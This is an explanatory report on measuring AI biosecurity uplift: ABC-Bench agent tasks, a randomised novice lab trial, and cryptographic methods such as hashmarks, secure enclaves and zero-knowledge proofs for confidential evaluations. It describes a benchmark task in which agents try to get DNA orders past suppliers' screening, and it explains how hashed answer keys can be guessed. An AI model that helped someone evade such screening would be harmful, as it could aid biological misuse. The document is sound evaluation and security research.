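Automatic scoring limits what a benchmark can cover. A program can easily check computer code or a DNA sequence, but it can't test whether someone would notice that a dish of cells looks unhealthy. The researchers acknowledge that their current tasks are "largely achievable by writing code".

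### What the agents had to do

In one task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. The third task tests whether the agent can get an order past the checks that suppliers use to avoid selling dangerous DNA.

Software grades all three tasks. It checks that the designed pieces would join correctly and that a supplier could make them. It runs the robot program in a simulator and checks the ingredients, quantities and incubation. It also screens the agent's DNA orders in several ways. Agents earn partial credit for each requirement they meet.

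The researchers ran each task ten times on eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores leave out refusals:

| Task | Average expert score | Lowest and highest model scores | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% | 70% and 100% | Three models refused at least half the time |
| Getting past suppliers' checks | 22% | 39% and 78% (four models) | Three models always refused, and one did so 90% of the time |
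| Programming a robot | 20% | 51% and 100% | One model refused 10% of the time |

Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task, working without AI for up to five hours. They had doctorates or similar industry experience and knew how to program.

The comparison probably favours the models. The experts had to write code for design work that they would normally do by hand or with specialised software, and some lost marks for programming mistakes. They also used an early version of the instructions. Although that version gave more hints about the biology, the researchers later refined the models' version to get the best performance from them. The scores are good evidence that agents can do these tasks, but weaker evidence that they are better molecular biologists than the experts.

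The researchers also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini and standard materials from a commercial kit. An assistant loaded the model's programs onto the robot and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the right DNA. Three successes don't show that the model is reliable, since a model that worked only half the time would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight. But success was more common than in the simulator, perhaps because the model kept correcting its program until it ran. A stand-in can therefore be either harder or easier than the real task.

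### What the researchers withheld

The researchers published the instructions for designing DNA pieces and for programming the robot, but withheld those for getting past suppliers' checks. They recognise that publishing any such test can draw attention to a hazard, but point out that the public literature already documents the abilities they test.

That defence fits the two tasks whose instructions the researchers published. It fits the third poorly, because in the same paper they attribute the models' lower scores on that task to the lack of any published method. They were therefore right to withhold its instructions. Doing so reduces the attention hazard but doesn't remove it, because the paper still describes the task's purpose and how the software marks it.

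### Multiplying the steps

The three tasks correspond to some of the steps in obtaining a dangerous DNA sequence. An appendix outlines a longer series of steps that begins with choosing a pathogen. If a benchmark covered every step, its scores could help researchers estimate whether a model could complete the whole series.

The simplest method is to multiply the chances of success. Suppose an invented path has five steps and a person with a model has an 80% chance at each. The overall chance is:

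0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

Small improvements at each step compound quickly in such a chain. If a better model raised the chance of success at each step to 90%, the overall chance would rise to 59%.

The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Independence is unlikely when the same person attempts every step. At one extreme, the same 80% of people succeed at every step and the rest fail at all of them, so the overall chance is 80%. At the other, a different fifth of the people fails at each step and nobody finishes. Five scores of 80% are therefore compatible with any overall figure from 0 to 80%.

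People can also retry a failed step. With two independent attempts at each step, the chance of success per step rises to 96% and the overall chance to 82%. This works only if they can tell that an attempt has failed, because an unnoticed error can spoil every later step.

The assumption that the tests cover every step is just as doubtful. If the testers leave out one of the five steps because it is too hazardous, the other four give a 41% chance of success, which is the overall chance only if the missing step always succeeds. If people manage the missing step 10% of the time, the overall chance is about 4%. The 41% is an upper limit for that path, and it may be far too high, since the most hazardous step could also be the hardest. An attacker might also find another path that avoids a difficult step, and then the estimate would be too low.

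The ABC-Bench scores can't be used in this calculation because they include partial marks, and calculating for a chain requires the percentage of attempts that fully succeed. An agent that always meets four out of five requirements scores 80%, even if the unmet requirement means its product never works.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The main test of whether models help people with real laboratory work is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign participants to groups by chance. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

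Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of experience with the main methods. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they could work in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday. Everyone could use the internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use no AI models. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August. The companies' safety filters were off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before the groups were drawn.

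The participants had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff set the goals but gave no technical instructions, and the list of supplies included items nobody needed. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

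| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only four people with models and five without completed all the core tasks, so the trial found no significant benefit from using models, but it could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for far more people to finish, 18.8% of those without models and 40.4% of those with them.

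After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model for more precision. They estimated that AI assistance makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Very large effects therefore look unlikely for these AI models and users, but a modest benefit is more likely than none.

Other results also point to a modest benefit. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These comparisons are weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because they largely repeat one another: anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

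### What the trial shows about independence

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the chance of finishing as the product of the chances of completing each core task. The trial's results can be used to check this. Multiplying the success rates in the table gives 2.0% with models and 1.2% without, but the actual completion rates were 5.2% and 6.6%.

Part of the difference comes from the rules, which required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. But even multiplying only the success rates for DNA assembly and virus production predicts about four finishers across both groups, and nine finished. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who did well at one task tended to do well at the next.

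Hong and colleagues had allowed for this when planning the trial. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between success at growing cells and success at producing the virus. If the tasks were independent, they would have expected about 13% of participants to finish without models. The assumed correlation raised that to 18.8%.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The results surprised most of the 77 forecasters and experts who had given predictions to Parry, Williams and colleagues (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would finish. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% without models and 40% with them.

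The novices may have scored low because they lacked tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But more than half of the people without models learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because researchers usually learn it from one another.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give another explanation. They and a colleague, working for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on assembling DNA, which begins with choosing which of the supplied pieces to join and how, a step that needs no manual skill.

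Of the 60 people with access to models who requested materials, 12 completed the task. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of the 29 who could have. Laboratory skill had seemed to be the obstacle because the original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many had requested several pieces, including wrong ones.

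The 41% may overstate how well the others would have done with the right pieces, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know. Still, their analysis shows that a mistake made before any laboratory work began ruled out success for about half of those who requested materials. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, so a new trial might show more uplift.

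This finding also helps explain why computer tests gave such different results. In Zhang's trial of computer-based work, described earlier, novices with models averaged 78% on ABC-Bench's DNA design task, compared with 17% for novices with only the internet. A benchmark question contains all the information a model needs, so a novice can copy it. In the laboratory, participants had to work out what to tell the model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly when given poor prompts. The exception in Zhang's trial was a test of long virology tasks, on which people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%.

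### How close are the stand-ins to the real work?

A harmless task may be easier than the dangerous one it stands in for. Active Site acknowledges this about the virus it chose, which is generally simpler to build than influenza and can't reproduce on its own. Hong and colleagues also simplified the DNA assembly. They used unrelated materials for each task, so nobody carried a single project from beginning to end, and they warn against concluding from their results that a novice could do so.

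If the real work is harder, the trial's success rates overestimate what novices could achieve. The effect on uplift is less clear, since a model might be of little use for a harder task, or it might help more because there are more problems to solve. Most of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success in the trial's tasks would be strongly correlated with the ability to build an influenza virus. They saw a weaker link with the risk of an outbreak, which also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one. These are informed opinions that nobody can safely test by experiment.

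*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, the gap between the stand-in and the real task is smaller than the objection assumes. The trial supports the argument for growing cells, but much less for assembling DNA or producing a virus, tasks that most participants failed.

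Another objection is that Active Site provided the laboratory, equipment and supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out this part of the work. This omission doesn't bias the comparison between the groups, because both had the same laboratory. But participants had fewer steps to complete than an attacker would, so the 5.2% completion rate is not an estimate of an attacker's chance of success. The trial also didn't measure how much a model would help with finding supplies or setting up a laboratory.

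Other conditions made the task harder than it might be for an attacker. Participants had about 156 hours, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, whereas a determined person could take months. Some participants also used the models very little. Forty per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Yet neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at growing cells.

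Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, addresses these doubts in an essay for METR (2026). Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate the real effect, and recommends using them alongside other evidence. The trial also covers only one threat, a novice trying to do laboratory work. Trials with expert teams working on new weapons would be harder to design, because researchers would have to recruit the teams, define success for work that nobody has done before, and supervise that work more closely.

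### Trials take longer than model releases

Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared in February 2026, six months after it ended. The strongest models have since improved a good deal, as their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show. The trial is still a useful baseline, but it is poor evidence about what a novice could do with a model released this autumn.

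There is little other laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which employees with no laboratory experience had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular substance. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. The pilot had ten participants, which was enough to show how to run such a study but too few to measure a modest effect. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, although Active Site intends to repeat it.

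Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year, while companies continue to test each new model on benchmarks. The trials would show whether high benchmark scores still overstate the help people get. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly simple. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials.

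However, repeating the trial at its present size may not be enough to detect a change. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with models to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. With about 77 people in each group, researchers could not distinguish that from the 5.2% who finished in 2025. By a standard formula, they would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting even a rise from 5% to 10%. Measuring success at the smaller steps would require fewer people, but it is less direct evidence that someone could complete the whole process.

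The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial found a serious danger in a hosted model, the company could strengthen its safeguards, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk might be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. A company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded the weights, so a trial that ends after release is too late to keep a dangerous model from spreading.

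## Hashmarks and secure enclaves: testing without revealing the questions

Sharing a test by agreement, as SecureBio does, and keeping it secret, as governments do, both depend on trust. An outsider who tests a hosted model has to send the questions to the developer's computers in readable form and rely on a promise that nobody will store them. The public then has to trust the score that the tester or the developer reports. Cryptography could replace some of this trust with technical guarantees.

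### How a hashmark works

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a way to let anyone test a model on hazardous subjects without giving them the answers. The method borrows from password storage. Instead of storing each password, a website can store its hash, a scrambled code that is easy to calculate from the original text but practically impossible to turn back into it. When someone logs in, the website hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash.

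A hashmark is a benchmark with hashed answers, which its authors produce as follows:

1. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. They mix the question into each hash, so the same answer to two different questions produces two different codes.
2. An auditor sends each expert the questions written by the others. The experts answer those they can and return the hashes.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
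4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers.

A developer can then ask a model the questions, hash its replies in the same way and count the matches. The auditor never sees the answers, so no one has to hold a readable copy of the full answer key.

The main restriction is that answers must match exactly, because changing even one character produces a completely different hash. A model that names the right chemical but spells it differently gets no credit. Bricman therefore recommends questions with a single standard answer. Practical advice, such as why an experiment failed, can be worded in many ways, so a hashmark could test it only with multiple-choice questions, whose answers are easy to guess.

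### Guessing the answers

An attacker who can't reverse a hash can still hash one guess after another until a code matches. The longest this can take is the number of possible answers multiplied by the time per guess:

| Type of answer | Possible answers | At one second per guess | At one minute per guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Any combination of ten statements | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
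| One word from a list of 100,000 | 100,000 | 28 hours | 69 days |
| Four random words from that list | 10²⁰ | 3 trillion years | 190 trillion years |

The one-minute column reflects Bricman's main defence, a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. An honest tester hashes only one reply per question, so a 500-question test takes about eight hours. An attacker has to run the same one-minute hash for every guess.

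Slow hashing keeps only long, unpredictable answers safe. It does little for short ones, because an attacker can test guesses on many processors at once. At a minute per guess, 1,000 cores can test 100,000 guesses in 100 minutes, which costs about $83 per question if a core rents for five cents an hour. Multiple-choice answers are even easier to recover. If Li and colleagues had hashed the answers to all 3,668 WMDP questions this way, an attacker with a single core could recover them in about ten days.

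Real answers are rarely as unpredictable as four random words. An attacker can ask a language model for the hundred most likely answers and hash those first, which takes less than two hours with the slow hash. Bricman recognised this problem in 2023, and it has become more serious as models have improved.

Bricman replies that a model whose guesses include the right answer already has some of the knowledge. That is true, but the model's user may not know which of the hundred answers is right. Checking them against the hashmark identifies the right one, which gives the user the expert confirmation that makes an ordinary answer key hazardous.

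### The questions stay visible

Anyone can read the questions in a hashmark, so the attention hazard remains. Bricman adds that openly hiding the answers may tempt people to look for them. One suggested remedy is to mix the hazardous questions with many less sensitive ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are hazardous, a model could score 90% while missing all of them, or 10% while getting them all right.

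Another suggestion is to encrypt later questions so that only someone who has answered the earlier ones can read them. This would hide the most sensitive questions from most readers. But if a model failed an early question, its developer couldn't test it on the later ones, even if it could have answered them.

A hashmark also can't stop a developer from lying about the score, so it is useful mainly to developers who want to know what their own models can do. Bricman presented the idea as a design, without testing it on real models, and no one seems to have tested it that way since.

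### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer. The computer's chips encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. *TRUCE* (2024) proposed that a developer encrypt its model and a test author encrypt the questions so that only an enclave could open them. Neither would ever see the other's material.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the two sides can trust a machine that neither can look inside. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs the hash with a key derived from that number. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the software they agreed to use. If both checks pass, the two sides send in the model and the questions over encrypted connections.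 The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

The signed hash shows which program is running, but that program could still copy the questions and send them out, so each side needs to inspect the other's code. Owners can redact trade secrets in their code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data anywhere.

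### From substitutes to real secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such tests, ran a pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). The enclave was real, but the pilot used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI had released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models. It also used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential data.

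Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it this way, but it couldn't show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model.

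*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced double-blind tests of a Google DeepMind model in August 2026. The company supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered harms including CBRN weapons, explosives and cyber attacks, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own unreleased prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, these were the first such tests of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

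The technical report gives no scores, so the tests are evidence about the method, not about Gemini. The prompts were meant to draw out harmful replies, so the tests are closer to BioTIER than to a test of knowledge. AVERI's staff also decrypted and judged the model's possibly hazardous replies, so more than a score left the enclave.

### Who still has to be trusted

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't work together to break it. In the 2026 pilot, Google was the cloud company, but as the model's owner it was also the party that was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's report on its software. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

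These gaps matter most if a tester suspects deliberate cheating, in which case the tester should insist on using another company's cloud. They matter less if the concern is prompts ending up in training data by accident, because the pilot's arrangement already protects against that better than a promise not to keep records.

The hardware is another weak point. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, acknowledges that the method depends on trusting the hardware's suppliers. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA, which makes the H100 chip used in both pilots, says the chip's protections do not cover "sophisticated physical attacks".

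Larger models are harder to test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single H100, but the largest models need many chips. The report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model. Tests of agents pose a different problem. The agents in ABC-Bench could search the web, and a search query sent from an enclave could reveal part of a secret question.

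An enclave slows the work by less than 5%, so computing time is a minor concern. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. If the process became routine, SecureBio could test a new model without putting another readable copy of its questions on a company's computers.

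### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone verify that a statement is true without learning the private information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a company could use one to support a test score. The company publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to one exact model. It runs the test, then publishes the results with a proof that the model with that hash produced them. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

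The company could later attach a proof with the same hash to its replies, so users would know they were getting the model it had tested. This would have helped with Claude Sonnet 4, whose uplift trial used an earlier version.

Bricman suggested combining such proofs with hashmarks so that a developer could no longer invent a score. The developer would still see the questions, because it has to run the model on them. Hiding them from the developer requires a secure enclave or something similar.

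Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds per run of a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving the answers to all of WMDP would take more than two weeks.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced a much faster system, FlashProve. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a rival system, reports that FlashProve can handle Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters. On one H100, FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second, in passages of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only the token that follows the passage, which is enough for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter. If each WMDP question fits in one passage, proving all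 3,668 answers would take about nine and a half hours.

Proofs for a large model are therefore practical for a short test, though they still take a lot of computation. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation. The proof also applies to a simplified version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. On ordinary text, this version's first choice of the next token differed from the standard model's about 7% to 9% of the time.

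Long answers are a bigger difficulty. The strongest models often reason for far more than 1,024 tokens before they answer. A company could produce a proof with less computation by making the model answer at once, but the proven score might then be too low, as with Beam's chemistry test.

Solberg's own system covers whole replies within contexts of up to 16,384 tokens and takes 41 to 50 times the ordinary computing time. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Running WMDP five or six times would produce that many. No one appears to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a leading company's score on a test of hazardous knowledge.

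### What cryptography leaves to people

Even with a perfect enclave or proof, someone has to write and store the hazardous questions. An enclave that keeps a developer from leaking them cannot prevent a leak from the question writer's own computer. MLCommons obtained the AILuminate prompts from outside suppliers under strict non-disclosure terms, so the first protection against leaks was an ordinary contract.

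A valid proof also can't show that the company chose fairly which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research on a company that tested 27 private versions of its models on a public ranking and published only the best result. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a company might prefer to publish the lowest score.

Cryptography also can't show that the questions are any good, and hiding them makes faults harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues discovered the guessable answers in WMDP because they could read the questions. OpenAI's staff could read the transcripts from one of its private tests, which is how they found that the name of a setting had given away answers. The developer can't read the questions or the transcripts in a double-blind test, so the test's author has to find such faults alone or let independent experts look at the questions. Outsiders can read a hashmark's questions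 but can't check its answer key. If the experts who supplied the key agreed on a wrong answer, a model that gave the right one would fail to match, and its developer couldn't tell why.
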